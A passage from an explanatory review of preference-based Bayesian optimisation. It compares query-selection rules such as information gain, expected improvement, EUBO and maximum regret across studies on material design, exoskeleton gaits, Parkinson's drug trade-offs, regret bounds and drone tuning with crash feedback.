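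After 15 informative questions, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of participants' answers to random test questions. It predicted 62% after 15 random questions, and the weighted-sum model also predicted 62% after informative ones. Participants rated the robot's final shot an average of 6.9 out of 9 after informative questions, compared with 5.1 after random ones. The improvement in predictions was measured with only five test questions per person, but the ratings support it.

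Zhang and colleagues tried a similar method on the vibrations of a game controller, which had four parameters, including intensity and rhythm. Thirteen people each compared 40 pairs of vibrations, taking a little under 13 minutes on average. They also rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5, and the model included more noise for choices they were less sure of.

The resulting maps correctly predicted 92% of choices in four test comparisons per person, but the tests were easy. Three of the four compared the vibration that the model ranked highest with one it ranked clearly lower, and the fourth used two vibrations that it predicted would differ a lot in value. Participants also tuned a favourite vibration by hand, which provided a harder test. On average, the model ranked that favourite above only 81% of all possible vibrations, although it should have been near the top. Zhang and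 colleagues describe the maps as low-resolution, which seems right for 40 answers about four parameters.

### Mapping everything except the worst options

A system that maps the whole function will also explore regions the person dislikes, which matters more when a bad option hurts. Li and colleagues faced this problem with Atalante, an exoskeleton that moves the wearer's hips, knees and ankles. They distinguish optimisation (finding the best gait for one person) from understanding (learning how that person values gaits in general). They designed their algorithm, ROIAL (region of interest active learning), for understanding, without trying to map gaits so bad that the person would never want to repeat them.

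The researchers varied step length, step duration, and how far the pelvis rolls and pitches. They divided these parameters into 10, 7, 5 and 5 levels, which makes 1,750 possible gaits. After each gait the person gave it one of four labels:

- very bad: it feels unsafe, or so uncomfortable that they never want to repeat it
- bad: they dislike it but don't feel unsafe or uncomfortable
- neutral: they would be willing to try it again
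- good: they would be willing to walk this way for a long time.

They could also say whether they preferred the gait to the previous one. A label with four categories can carry two bits, twice as much as a choice. Unlike a choice, it can also show that a gait is unbearable rather than just worse than another. The labels tie the valuation function to fixed thresholds, and a gait counts as very bad if its value is below the lowest threshold, $b_1$.

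But labels can drift just as ratings can. Li and colleagues expected labels to be noisier than choices, since a person has to remember every earlier gait to label a new one consistently. They used only four categories because finer ones would be harder to use reliably.

To choose each new gait, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw 500 of the 1,750 gaits at random, to keep the computation fast.
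2. Keep only those whose upper confidence bound is above the discomfort threshold:

$$\mu(x) + \lambda\, s(x) > b_1.$$

3. Show the gait with the highest information gain, counting both its label and its comparison with the previous gait.

The number $\lambda$ controls how readily the algorithm excludes a gait. At 0.45, the value used with people, it excludes a gait once the model estimates at least a 67% chance that the gait is very bad. At −0.45, it would do so at 33%. In simulations, the stricter setting led to fewer very bad options. With that setting, the algorithm predicted choices among the remaining options about as well as a version with no restriction, and predicted labels slightly better.

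The experiment was therefore fairly permissive, and the algorithm could still give a participant a gait that would probably feel very bad. Li and colleagues contrast this with work on safe exploration, where a single bad choice could be catastrophic, so the algorithm has to assume the worst about anything uncertain. An uncomfortable step or two in an exoskeleton is tolerable, and assuming the worst would leave much of the valuation function unlearned.

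### What the walking maps revealed

Three people without disabilities each tried 40 gaits. The first 30 trained the model and the last 10 tested it, and the participants didn't know when the test began. For each person's test, the researchers picked at least two gaits that the model predicted would be bad, two neutral and two good, plus four at random. They left out any that the model predicted would be very bad.

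Most of the predicted labels were within one category of the person's actual label, even though the model had data on fewer than 2% of the gaits. But this is a weak test with only four categories, because a model that always predicted "neutral" would be within one category of every label except "very bad". The result shows that the maps were roughly right, but not that they can be used to distinguish a good gait from an acceptable one.

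The maps were more useful for comparing people. All three participants strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll and the least pelvis pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. Li and colleagues also estimated how much each parameter influenced each person's valuation:

| Participant | Step length | Step duration | Pelvis roll | Pelvis pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most experienced) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
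| 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 3 (first time in an exoskeleton) | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Roll and duration mattered most to the two experienced users, while pitch mattered most to the newcomer. A search for each person's best gait would probably have missed this difference. It would have collected most of its answers near each user's favourite, where the parameters vary too little to show which ones matter. It would also rarely have returned to the disliked gaits, so it couldn't have established that all three users disliked the same ones.

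The study included only one newcomer, so the difference could easily be between individuals and unrelated to experience. Li and colleagues say that firm conclusions would require trials with people who have paraplegia, for whom Atalante was built.

### Computing the question directly

All these systems choose their next question by scoring a list of candidates. The list gets long quickly, since even 500 options make 124,750 pairs. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates what the most informative pair should look like.

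Their model represents the person as a single point among the options, their ideal, and assumes that they prefer whichever option is closer to it. The pair then follows from the model's current beliefs about where the ideal is:

- The midpoint of the pair is the current best guess, which makes both answers equally likely.
- The two options lie on opposite sides of it, in the direction where the guess is most uncertain.
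- A search over a single number sets the distance between them.

If the system has a good estimate of how dark the artist's material should be but not of how shiny, it shows him two equally dark materials, one shinier than its best estimate and one duller.

The distance matters because Nadagouda and colleagues also change the assumption about when people make mistakes. In the usual model, a larger difference in value always makes a choice easier. They argue that people also struggle when two options have almost nothing in common, so in their model the noise grows with an option's distance from the ideal. The best pair to ask about is therefore a moderate distance apart. Their assumption is plausible, but their experiments test how quickly the method learns, not whether people answer this way.

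When the system can show only options from a fixed list, it uses the calculated pair to narrow the list, then scores the remaining pairs. On a dataset of people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, this was about as accurate as scoring every pair and much faster. That could make information gain practical in live use, where the person waits for each question.

The speed comes from assuming a single ideal point. Someone like Alice, with three favourite room temperatures, doesn't have one. In the slider example, where the valuation function has two peaks, a system using this model might settle on a point between them that the person doesn't like at all. For valuation functions like these, a Gaussian process and a long list of candidates are still safer.

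### Information about what?

Learning the whole function can produce a lot of detail that nobody will use. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) still use information gain, but about the quantity that a later decision depends on rather than $f$. They study the choice between two kinds of drug for Parkinson's disease. Either kind can improve some symptoms and worsen others, so doctors have to judge which overall result is better.

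The system shows a clinician two possible results for a patient, each described by 13 scores for things like tremor, sleep and hallucinations, and asks which is better. BALD would ask about any trade-off that the model is unsure of. The targeted rule asks only about trade-offs that affect the probability that one drug would give a patient a better result than the other. If both drugs affect sleep in the same way, learning how much sleep matters is unlikely to change which drug is better.

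On partly simulated data from real patients, the targeted rule estimated the drugs' effects more accurately than existing rules with the same number of questions, and led to better treatment choices. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses information gain (BALD) to learn first which of several typical patterns of preference a person fits, and then the details within that pattern.

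Targeting questions helps only if someone knows in advance what the answers will be used for. The doctors know this because they know which two drugs they are choosing between. Li and colleagues couldn't have targeted their questions this way, because they didn't know beforehand that pelvis pitch would matter so much to the newcomer.

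## What is saved by looking only for the best option

The artist does know what his answers are for. He wants to find one material and doesn't need to know how he would rank the others. Brochu and colleagues argued in 2007 that the task in such cases is optimisation, not regression, which tries to fit the valuation function equally well everywhere. They illustrate this with two models of the same curve, one that fits well overall but no better at the peak than elsewhere, and one that is wrong over most of the curve but accurate around the peak. The second model is all the artist needs. Regression would eventually find the peak too, but only after he had compared many materials irrelevant to what he wants.

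The slider example ended with a model of the second kind. But a model can also be accurate around the wrong peak, as the purely exploiting system's was at 0.30. To be confident that it has found the highest peak, a system needs at least a rough map of the rest of the space, good enough to rule out a higher one. Searching for the best option therefore saves only the work of adding detail to that map in the parts of the space that turn out not to matter.

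### The 2007 simulations

Brochu and colleagues first measured the saving on artificial functions with two, four and six sliders. They built each function by evaluating the curve $\sin x + x/3 + \sin 12x$ at each slider's setting and adding the values. With two sliders, they also subtracted 1 and replaced negative values with 0. The curve has three peaks between 0 and 1, counting the one at the right-hand end, so the functions have 9, 81 and 729 peaks. A simulated person answered 50 queries without error. After each answer, they measured the simple regret of the model's highest-ranked option, averaged over 20 runs.

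With two sliders, expected improvement did better after 20 queries than maximum variance after 50. With four, expected improvement kept getting closer until it found the best option, while maximum variance soon levelled off. With six, both did badly, though expected improvement came closer. According to the researchers, this was because 50 queries can't cover a space that large, so the model remained uncertain almost everywhere.

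The paper's text describes the baseline in the simulations as maximum variance, but the caption under the graphs describes it as query points selected at random. If the caption is right, the simulations show only that expected improvement is better than chance. The discrepancy may not matter much, because maximum variance was hardly better than chance in tests with people.

### Finding a material that is already on the screen

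In that study, five people used the artist's tool to find a target picture, which the computer had selected at random from 38 materials. They could see the target, and at each step they clicked on whichever of two pictures looked more like it. For each trial, the computer also selected one of three methods at random, and neither the participants nor the experimenter knew which one. Each method had 50 trials. One method was a Latin hypercube, a random scheme that spreads its samples evenly along every slider.

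| Method | Mean clicks to find the target | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 8.56 | 5.23 |
| Maximum variance | 17.87 | 8.60 |
| Latin hypercube | 18.40 | 7.87 |

Expected improvement more than halved the number of clicks, and the gap is much too large to be due to chance. But the other two methods were weak baselines. A tool with no model that went through the 38 materials in random order, showing two in the first question and one new one in each later question, would reach the target after 18.5 clicks on average. Maximum variance saved less than one click compared with that.

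This makes the study weak evidence about searching versus mapping, because maximum variance is a poor mapping method. Brochu and colleagues suspected that it kept selecting materials from the corners of the space, which revealed little about the rest. BALD would have been a better mapping method to compare against, but it didn't appear until 2011.

The study didn't include a pure mapping method either. With every method, one of the two pictures was always the option with the highest estimated value, so half the pictures were used for exploitation. That probably helped maximum variance, which might otherwise have shown that option only by chance.

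Giving people the target probably helped the expected improvement method. Someone matching a picture on the screen has a valuation function that peaks at the target and stays the same throughout the search, so moving towards whatever they picked last is fairly safe. An artist who has only a rough idea, or who would be happy with either of two very different materials, might need more exploration. The researchers acknowledged that the task would be an unrealistic test of the interface, but said they only wanted to test the model.

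### Searching against a good map

A closer test would compare a search with information gain, which makes much better maps. Options A, B and C from the earlier example show why a search might still do better. The incumbent is worth exactly 1.0, the other three values are independent, and the noise on each difference has variance 1.

| Pair | Information gain about the valuation function (bits) |
|---|---|
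| B and C | 0.37 |
| A and B | 0.26 |
| Incumbent and B | 0.24 |
| A and C | 0.19 |
| Incumbent and C | 0.17 |
| Incumbent and A | 0.02 |

Maximizing information gain selects B and C, the two options whose values are most uncertain under the model, even though neither answer would change the system's recommendation. If one option must be the incumbent, the most informative pair is the incumbent and B, which EUBO also selected when the person made no mistakes.

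In their 2023 paper, Bıyık and colleagues tested exactly this restriction. They used three simulators: a car with another car cutting in front of it, a robot that tosses a capsule into baskets, and a jointed robot that swims. These describe each movement with four, two and ten features respectively. For each simulator, the researchers prepared 1,000 movements to choose from, drew a valuation function at random from the Gaussian process prior, and had a simulated person answer 200 questions. They repeated this 50 times with each of four rules:

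| Rule | Options shown | Seconds to choose a query (driving) |
|---|---|---|
| Full information gain | The most informative pair | 83 |
| Information gain with one option fixed | The option with the highest estimated value, and the most informative opponent | 0.12 |
| Thompson sampling | The option picked last, and the best option under a random draw | 0.005 |
| Random | Any two | Less than 0.0001 |

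They judged every rule both on how accurately its model predicted other choices and on its simple regret. Random queries did worst on regret. Full information gain made the best predictions, while Thompson sampling and the rule with one fixed option were poor at predicting choices. On regret, the order depended on the simulator:

- In the tossing task, the three rules other than random queries did about equally well, arguably because the best of 1,000 movements is easy to find when there are only two features.
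- In the driving task, the rule with one fixed option reduced regret fastest at first, but full information gain overtook it and finished with the lowest regret.
- In the swimming task, the rule with one fixed option had the lowest regret throughout all 200 questions.

Bıyık and colleagues think that the fixed option sometimes hurt in the driving task because the rule neglected movements it had wrongly rated as poor. Any search that stops exploring too early risks this error. The 200 questions gave full information gain enough time to find such movements, but the artist's 50 might not.

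The saving from looking only for the best option therefore looks smaller than it did in 2007 when the comparison is with a method that estimates the whole valuation function well. Full information gain clearly beat random queries at finding the best option, whereas maximum variance had barely beaten them. The result also shows that it isn't always necessary to choose between a good recommendation and a good estimate of the whole function, at least when many questions can be asked.

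Fixing one option in each pair also saves a lot of computing time. With 1,000 movements, it reduces the number of pairs to score from 499,500 to 999. Scoring all the pairs takes 83 seconds per query, so the artist would wait over an hour in total for 50 questions, compared with six seconds when one option is fixed.

Thompson sampling did surprisingly badly for a method known for keeping cumulative regret low. It fell behind both information-gain rules in the driving task, and eventually in the swimming task. The researchers suggest that it often showed two movements of similar value, so the simulated person's answers were close to random. The comparison left out expected improvement and EUBO, so it doesn't show how well the strongest search rules would have done. Because the researchers drew the valuation functions from the model's own prior, the model's uncertainty estimates were probably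 more accurate than they would be with a real person.

### Information about the best option

Fixing one option is a shortcut. A more direct approach would be to keep information gain but apply it to the location of the best option, $x^*$, instead of the whole function:

$$IG^* = H[y \mid D] - E_{x^*}\,H[y \mid x^*, D].$$

The first term is the same as before. The second is how uncertain the answer would still be if the system learned which option was best and nothing else.

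Bıyık and colleagues rejected this approach because the second term is hard to compute. The system would have to draw complete valuation functions from the posterior and keep only those that peak at a particular $x^*$. If one of 1,000 options has a 0.1% chance of being the best, the system keeps only about one draw in a thousand for that option. It would need about 100,000 draws to keep 100, and it needs a similar collection for every option that might be the best. Sorting one large batch of draws by where each function peaks would avoid starting again for each option, but most of the groups would still be tiny. On a continuous slider, the chance that a draw peaks at any exact setting is zero.

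With only four options, the calculation is manageable. Comparing the incumbent with B gives about 0.14 bits of information about which option is best, and comparing B with C gives about 0.10. This reverses the order of the two comparisons in the table above, as hoped.

Maximising information about $x^*$ might not be quite the right goal, even if that information were easy to compute. If the artist's two favourite materials are almost identical, a system could ask many questions to work out which is better. Each answer would count as information about $x^*$, but the artist would gain almost nothing from it. EUBO and the knowledge gradient avoid this problem because they measure how much value an answer is expected to add.

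### Pairs of possible favourites

*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) takes a different approach that also counts value. It studies robots that plan a path by adding up weighted features, such as speed and distance to other cars, and learn the weights from a person's choices. Very different weights can produce the same best path, and then it doesn't matter which of them is right. In a driving task with 3,000 randomly drawn sets of weights, the errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clusters.

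Their rule imagines two valuation functions that both fit the answers so far, $f_a$ and $f_b$, with best options $x_a$ and $x_b$. If the person's true function is $f_a$ but the system settles on $f_b$, it will recommend $x_b$, and the person loses $f_a(x_a) - f_a(x_b)$. The rule looks for the two functions where this mistake would be worst in both directions, weighted by how probable the functions are. Written with values instead of the costs that the robots use, it maximises

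$$p(f_a)\,p(f_b)\,\big[f_a(x_a) - f_a(x_b) + f_b(x_b) - f_b(x_a)\big],$$

and shows the person $x_a$ and $x_b$. If two functions have the same best option, the score is zero, however much they disagree about everything else. Both options shown are also the person's favourite under some plausible function, so the rule would never ask about two options that it knows to be poor.

Wilde and colleagues compared the maximum-regret rule with the information-gain rule from *Asking Easy Questions* in three simulations, each with ten questions and 200 repetitions. In a driving task with four features, information gain learned the weights better, but the two rules led to equally good paths. In a version with more features, the typical path under the maximum-regret rule was close to the best one by question 8. Information gain made little progress after question 6 and finished with a median path about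 5% worse than the best.

The difference was largest for a robot crossing a building with 18 areas that the user had marked as desirable or undesirable. Nearly every maximum-regret run found the user's best path after five questions, while information gain still had an average error of about 15% after eight. Maximum regret succeeded even though neither rule learned the weights at all well.

The questions were also easier. In the four-feature driving task, the simulated user had a 94% chance on average of picking the better path, compared with 84% under information gain. The two options in a pair with a large possible regret usually differ a lot in value, which made them easier for the simulated users to tell apart, although the rule wasn't designed for this. The researchers didn't test whether such pairs are also easier for real people.

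They also tested whether good paths stay good when the situation changes. They gave the robot imperfect weights, measured how good its path was in the original driving scene, and then moved the other car. Paths that were good in the original scene were usually good in the new ones, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two errors, compared with only 0.28 for errors in the weights. This supports learning only the best option, but it didn't hold for the robot in the building. A driver's preferred following distance applies in every scene, but each of the building robot's features concerned one area and mattered only on routes through it. You can't learn what a user thinks of an area from a route that avoids it, so when the start and goal moved, the error on the old route didn't predict the error on the new one.

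The main practical drawback is that the system must be able to find the best option under any candidate valuation function. This is easy for a few sliders, but for a robot it can mean solving a difficult planning problem many times before every question. Wilde and colleagues therefore solved the problem in advance for a limited set of weights.

*CRED* (2026) also shows only possible favourites, but goes back to choosing between them by information gain. It samples many sets of weights, keeps a diverse few, works out the best movement under each, and shows the most informative pair of these movements. It is unclear how much the restriction to possible favourites helps. When Wilde and colleagues limited information gain to possible best paths in the two driving tasks, the results didn't change. In the building, information gain did very badly without the restriction, and even with it did worse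 than maximum regret.

### Learning only what affects behaviour

Sometimes the system needs to learn more than the single best option but less than the whole function. A designer might need it to rank movements correctly, for example, without caring about the exact values behind the ranking. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer supply a measure $a(f, f')$ of how well two valuation functions agree on whatever matters. The system then picks the question whose answer is expected to produce the highest average agreement between two functions drawn at random from its updated beliefs.

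As Houlsby and colleagues did for information gain, Ellis and colleagues use Bayes' rule to avoid refitting the model for every possible answer. The score then depends on the current beliefs alone:

$$\sum_{y} \frac{E_{f,f'}\big[P(y \mid f)\,P(y \mid f')\,a(f,f')\big]}{E_{f}\big[P(y \mid f)\big]}.$$

For each possible answer $y$, the sum weights each pair of functions by how likely both are to produce $y$. The system can therefore draw one batch of functions and reuse it for every query it considers.

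Different measures of agreement produce different rules, with ordinary information gain as a special case. If $a$ is 1 when two functions have the same best option and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes a search for the best option. In the example with A, B and C, two draws agree about the best option 37% of the time. Comparing the incumbent with B would raise this to about 42%, but comparing B with C would raise it only to about 38%. With 1,000 options, two draws would rarely have the same best option, so it would probably work better to measure how much value is lost under each function by choosing the other's best option. The maximum-regret rule uses the same quantity, but takes the worst case over plausible functions instead of the average.

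Ellis and colleagues tested three other measures: whether two functions predict the same answers, whether they rank options similarly, and an established distance between reward functions. In each test the system learned in one setting and then had to perform in another:

- In an artificial task with 15 features, ten of the features were distributed differently in the second setting.
- In a simulated feeding task, the system asked about one model of robot arm to learn where a patient wanted the spoon, and then had to use another.
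- In a writing task, it learned from comments on a Reddit forum about veterinary questions, and then had to judge comments on a philosophy forum.

Their rules beat information gain in all three tasks, by up to 85%. The answers were simulated, and in the writing task even the "views on writing quality" were random weights on features such as readability and sentiment.

The comparison also favoured the new rules because they could use the designer's knowledge of what the second setting looked like, and information gain could not. Some of the improvement must therefore come from knowing where the valuation function would be used, and not from ignoring irrelevant detail. This may not be much of an objection in practice, since a designer with that knowledge would want to use it.

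In the writing task, the rule designed to produce similar rankings eventually did worse at producing them than the rule designed to predict answers. The researchers suggest that looking only one question ahead may be the reason.

### How much the saving depends on the decision

The choice between two Parkinson's drugs gives the clearest figures for how much a narrow goal can save. Giordani and colleagues varied how differently the drugs affected patients, and measured the error in the estimated probability that one drug would give the preferred result. They compared their targeted rule with BALD, with random questions and with a rule called EPIG. EPIG gathers information about which result the clinician would prefer in each relevant pair, while the targeted rule considers only the average over those pairs. These are the mean squared errors after 80 comparisons, multiplied by 1,000:

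| Difference between the drugs | Targeted | EPIG | BALD | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Mild | 2.4 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 10.6 |
| Strong | 1.3 | 6.6 | 18.3 | 24.3 |

The targeted rule's error was 14 times lower than BALD's when the drugs differed strongly, but it had no advantage when they hardly differed. If both drugs lead to nearly the same results, the probability is close to a half whatever the clinician prefers, so there is little to learn from a targeted question.

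In the mild case, the targeted rule was more accurate after 80 comparisons than BALD was after 120, so it saved at least a third of the questions. The gap narrowed with more questions, and by 150 comparisons BALD's error in the mild case had fallen to 1.7, against 0.3 for the targeted rule. The clinician was simulated, with preferences that followed a simple weighted sum, whereas real clinicians might disagree with one another or contradict themselves.

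### A comparison where the rule hardly mattered

One recent result seems to suggest that all this effort is unnecessary. Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LILO*, describe a system in which people comment on experimental results in ordinary language, and a language model turns the comments into choices between pairs. To have something to compare it with, they also ran searches that used only direct choices. Each round of such a search tried several new settings and then asked a simulated person, who made no mistakes, about two pairs of results. The researchers varied the rule for choosing those pairs and recorded the value of the best setting tried so far, on a scale from 0 to 1:

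| Rule for choosing pairs | After 8 rounds | After 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| EUBO, scoring a whole set of results | 0.844 | 0.939 |
| EUBO, scoring each pair separately | 0.843 | 0.928 |
| BALD | 0.836 | 0.939 |
| Random | 0.828 | 0.919 |

After 16 rounds, BALD had done exactly as well as the better version of EUBO, and random pairs were only 0.02 behind. With standard errors of 0.006 to 0.009, even that gap is not very secure. (The paper is also inconsistent about whether these averages cover all its test problems or only three.)

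The result doesn't show that mapping is as good as searching, because every version searched by using expected improvement to choose the new settings. The four rules decided only which of the results already collected the person should compare. BALD couldn't move the search into poor regions, since most of the results available to it came from settings that expected improvement had already picked as promising.

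Other tests by Kobalczyk and colleagues in the same paper suggest that the choice of rule matters more in other cases. For proposing new settings, expected improvement and the upper confidence bound generally did better than Thompson sampling. When the number of pairs the language model could label was limited, choosing those pairs with EUBO had a growing advantage over choosing them at random.

The artist's tool can't separate the two decisions in this way. It has no experiments to run between questions, so it can only try a new material by showing it to the artist. A rule that selects the wrong materials for the questions therefore also explores the wrong part of the space, and the artist has to look at the results.

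## What exploring costs the person, and when to stop

An artist can judge a bad material at a glance, but someone tuning an exoskeleton has to walk in every setting the system tries, and someone tuning a drone may have to retrieve it after a crash. The artist's tool can therefore aim for low simple regret, which is how far its final recommendation falls short of the best option, and limit only the number of questions it asks. A system that tunes an exoskeleton should also aim for low cumulative regret, the total shortfall of everything the wearer tries.

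### How far the two goals agree

Keeping cumulative regret low also keeps simple regret low, up to a point. Bubeck and colleagues note that if a system recommends an option at random, in proportion to how often it tried each one, its expected simple regret equals its expected cumulative regret divided by $n$, the number of rounds. Good strategies keep cumulative regret to about $\ln n$, so they can always get simple regret down to about $(\ln n)/n$.

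The conflict appears when the recommendation has to improve much faster than that. Bubeck and colleagues consider three or more options that each succeed or fail at their own fixed rate, such as medical treatments. Suppose a strategy keeps expected cumulative regret below a constant times $\varepsilon(n)$, whatever the success rates are. If the rates all differ and none is 100%, then for at least one ordering of the options

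$$E[r_n] \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best rates and $D$ doesn't depend on $n$. The ordering matters because a strategy that always picks the first treatment has no regret when the first treatment happens to be the best.

The proof relies on a run of bad luck. Suppose the best treatment works 60% of the time but has failed in all $m$ attempts so far, which happens with probability $0.4^m$. If the worst treatment has also failed every time, their records don't show which is better. A strategy with low cumulative regret soon stops trying a treatment that keeps failing, so $m$ is only about $c \ln n$ for some constant $c$. The probability of the unlucky run is then $0.4^{c \ln n} = n^{-0.92c}$, which shrinks only as a power of $n$. If the strategy gives each of three treatments a third of the $n$ attempts, the probability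 is $0.4^{n/3}$, which shrinks exponentially.

The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a shorter form of the result, $r_n \ge e^{-C R_n}$, where $r_n$ is simple regret, $R_n$ is cumulative regret and $C$ is a constant. Each halving of simple regret therefore raises the minimum cumulative regret by $(\ln 2)/C$.

The result is of little practical use with few trials. For treatments that work 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, Bubeck and colleagues' bound for equal testing guarantees a simple regret of at most 0.19 after 50 attempts, barely below the 0.2 that would come from recommending the worst treatment. After 3,000 attempts, the bound is below 0.00001.

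The conflict also nearly disappears if a guarantee must hold for every possible set of success rates at once. With $K$ options, no strategy can then guarantee that simple regret shrinks faster than $\sqrt{K/n}$. Equal testing and a strategy based on the upper confidence bound both come within a logarithmic factor of that rate.

### Regret when the person only chooses

These results assume that each trial returns a success or a failure. In 2009 Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims defined a version for choices, the dueling bandit, in which the system shows two options per round and learns only which one won. Its regret measures how often the best option $x^*$ would beat the two options shown:

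$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big[P(x^* \succ x_t) - \tfrac12\big] + \big[P(x^* \succ x'_t) - \tfrac12\big].$$

In the slider example, question 1 showed the settings 0.20 and 0.50, whose values are 0.64 and 0.92 below the best. With noise of variance 1 on each difference, the best setting would beat them 74% and 82% of the time. Those probabilities exceed one half by 0.24 and 0.32, so the question adds 0.56 to this regret. If regret is measured in value instead, the question adds 0.64 + 0.92 = 1.56.

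The two measures give very different results for disastrous options. In the probability version, no option can add more than ½, so one that falls short by 3 adds 0.499 and one that falls short by 30 adds 0.5. If a gait might throw the wearer off balance, the version based on value seems closer to what the wearer cares about.

Under either measure, a question adds nothing to the total only if both options are as good as the best. This makes the trade-off harsher for choices than for numerical measurements. A system can learn more about the option it rates best by measuring it again, but not by comparing it with itself, so to keep learning from choices it has to keep showing the person something that is probably worse.

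### Guarantees for Gaussian process models

For sliders, researchers have proved limits on how fast cumulative regret can grow. The limits depend on $\Gamma(n)$, the most information that $n$ observations could provide about the valuation function. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) compares two results from 2024:

- Wenjie Xu and colleagues keep one option from the previous question and add the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating it. Their bound grows as $(\Gamma(n)\,n)^{3/4}$.
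- Barna Pásztor, Parnian Kassraie and Andreas Krause choose the pair as if two players were picking in turn, which economists call a Stackelberg game. The first player picks an option, expecting the second to reply with its most dangerous opponent. The score is a pessimistic estimate of the first option's chance of winning. The bound grows as $\kappa^2\,\Gamma(n)\sqrt{n}$.

Both bounds leave out logarithmic factors. If $\Gamma(n)$ grows slowly, Xu's bound on the average regret per question halves when the number of questions rises 16-fold, and the other bound halves when it rises fourfold. But $\kappa$ can be very large, because it is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the curve that turns differences in value into choice probabilities. In the logistic model, if the largest difference in value is 5, then $\kappa$ is about 150 and $\kappa^2$ is over 22,000. For some common kernels, $\Gamma(n)$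 also grows so fast that the second bound may guarantee nothing.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, give a bound that grows as $\sqrt{\beta\, n\, \Gamma(n)}$, where $\beta$ sets how much the system explores. The bound has the same form as those for numerical measurements, perhaps because they measure information as if each trial returned a noisy number instead of a choice.

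None of these bounds is much use for a search with 50 questions. For the kernel used in the slider example, $\Gamma(n)$ grows as $(\ln n)^{d+1}$ with $d$ sliders. With six sliders and all constants set to 1, $\sqrt{n\,(\ln n)^7}$ stays above $n$ until $n$ reaches about two billion questions. Until then, the bound allows the average regret per question to be as large as it was at the start.

The proofs also assume that the person's valuation function never changes, that it is as smooth as the kernel implies, and that the person's mistakes are independent. Many practical methods, including the duelling Thompson sampling of González and colleagues, have no such guarantee.

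### Walking through the search

Liu and colleagues tested their method on five healthy people, with an average age of 25, who wore a hip exoskeleton on a treadmill. Six numbers described how strongly the motors pushed and pulled over a stride. The method follows 2020 work by Maegan Tucker and colleagues, who fitted a Gaussian process to the choices people made while walking in an exoskeleton.

For each comparison, the system picked two settings by the upper confidence bound, one with a larger weight on uncertainty and one with a smaller weight, so the wearer tried a bolder setting and a safer one. The weights shrank by a fixed proportion after each question. With the published parameters, a starting weight of 1.58 would still be 1.43 after 20 questions, so the shrinking weights alone did little to move the search from exploration to exploitation.

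Most of that shift probably came from a different part of the method, the way the system chose candidate settings. It drew most of them from around those that already had high estimated values and the rest at random, rather than considering the whole space. It also stayed within safety limits that the researchers had set in advance.

Each search lasted 20 comparisons. The system then compared its final setting with random ones, without telling the wearer that anything had changed. Wearers chose the final setting 90.7% of the time. The published percentages are consistent with 30 such choices per person, across two searches at each of three walking speeds.

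Random settings are a weak comparison, although the researchers kept them within a plausible range. They didn't compare the tuned settings with a single good setting for everyone, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from personalising. Walking with the tuned assistance used about 15% less energy than walking with the motors off, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of assistance. The best evidence for tuning comes from a test with only two people, in which peak muscle activity was higher with random settings than with tuned ones, by 19% at one speed and 23% at another.

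### When a trial fails outright

Someone wearing an exoskeleton can still compare an awkward stride with other strides, but a drone flight that ends with the drone hitting the floor leaves the person nothing to compare. Ordinary preferential Bayesian optimisation cannot record that an option was unacceptable rather than just worse. ROIAL dealt with this by asking for labels and estimating a discomfort threshold.

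Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, use a simpler method. The person can report any trial as a crash, whether the machine failed or they just strongly disliked the result. The system turns these reports into artificial answers:

1. When a setting crashes, it loses to every setting that has worked so far.
2. When a setting works, it beats every setting that has crashed so far.
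3. When both settings in a comparison work, the system also records the person's actual choice.

After 20 trials with five crashes, the model has 75 artificial answers in addition to the real ones. The kernel spreads their effect to nearby settings, so the system tends to avoid the whole region around a crash.

The researchers tested this in simulations with one to eight parameters, in which about half of each parameter space counted as a crash. In some versions, EUBO chose both settings to compare, and in others it chose one new setting to compare with an earlier one.

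| Options in each comparison | Crashes per trial without reports | Crashes per trial with reports |
|---|---|---|
| The best so far and a new one | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| The last one tried and a new one | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Two new ones | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The researchers emphasise the 63% reduction, from 0.30 to 0.11. With two new options the reduction was only a third, because EUBO crashed less often to begin with. This may be because EUBO counts only the better of the two options. If one is already good, a risky second option can raise the score but can't lower it. The best setting found was about as good with crash reports as without them, so avoiding crashes didn't seem to hinder the search.

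Stricter caution limited the search. Menn and colleagues also tested SafeOpt, which tries only settings that are safe with high probability according to its model. When the model was correct, SafeOpt rarely crashed, but it found no better settings than random search did. On the standard test functions, where the model was less accurate, SafeOpt sometimes never left the safe region where it started.

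The researchers then tried crash reports on three real machines. Three members of their laboratory each spent 15 trials tuning a small drone's backflip. One ended up with a small flip, another with a round one and the third with a fast one, after two or three crashes each. A trial with a crash took a median of 75 seconds, and a successful one 25. At those durations, cutting crashes from 30% of trials to 11% would shorten the average trial from 40 seconds to about 31.

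On a motorised pendulum that has to swing itself upright, learning with crash reports led to 4 failures in 20 trials, compared with 8 without them. When the pendulum carried an extra weight, the failures were 6 and 8. Random settings failed 9 times without the weight and 12 times with it. Each method had only one run in each condition, so the differences between the two learning methods could easily be due to chance.

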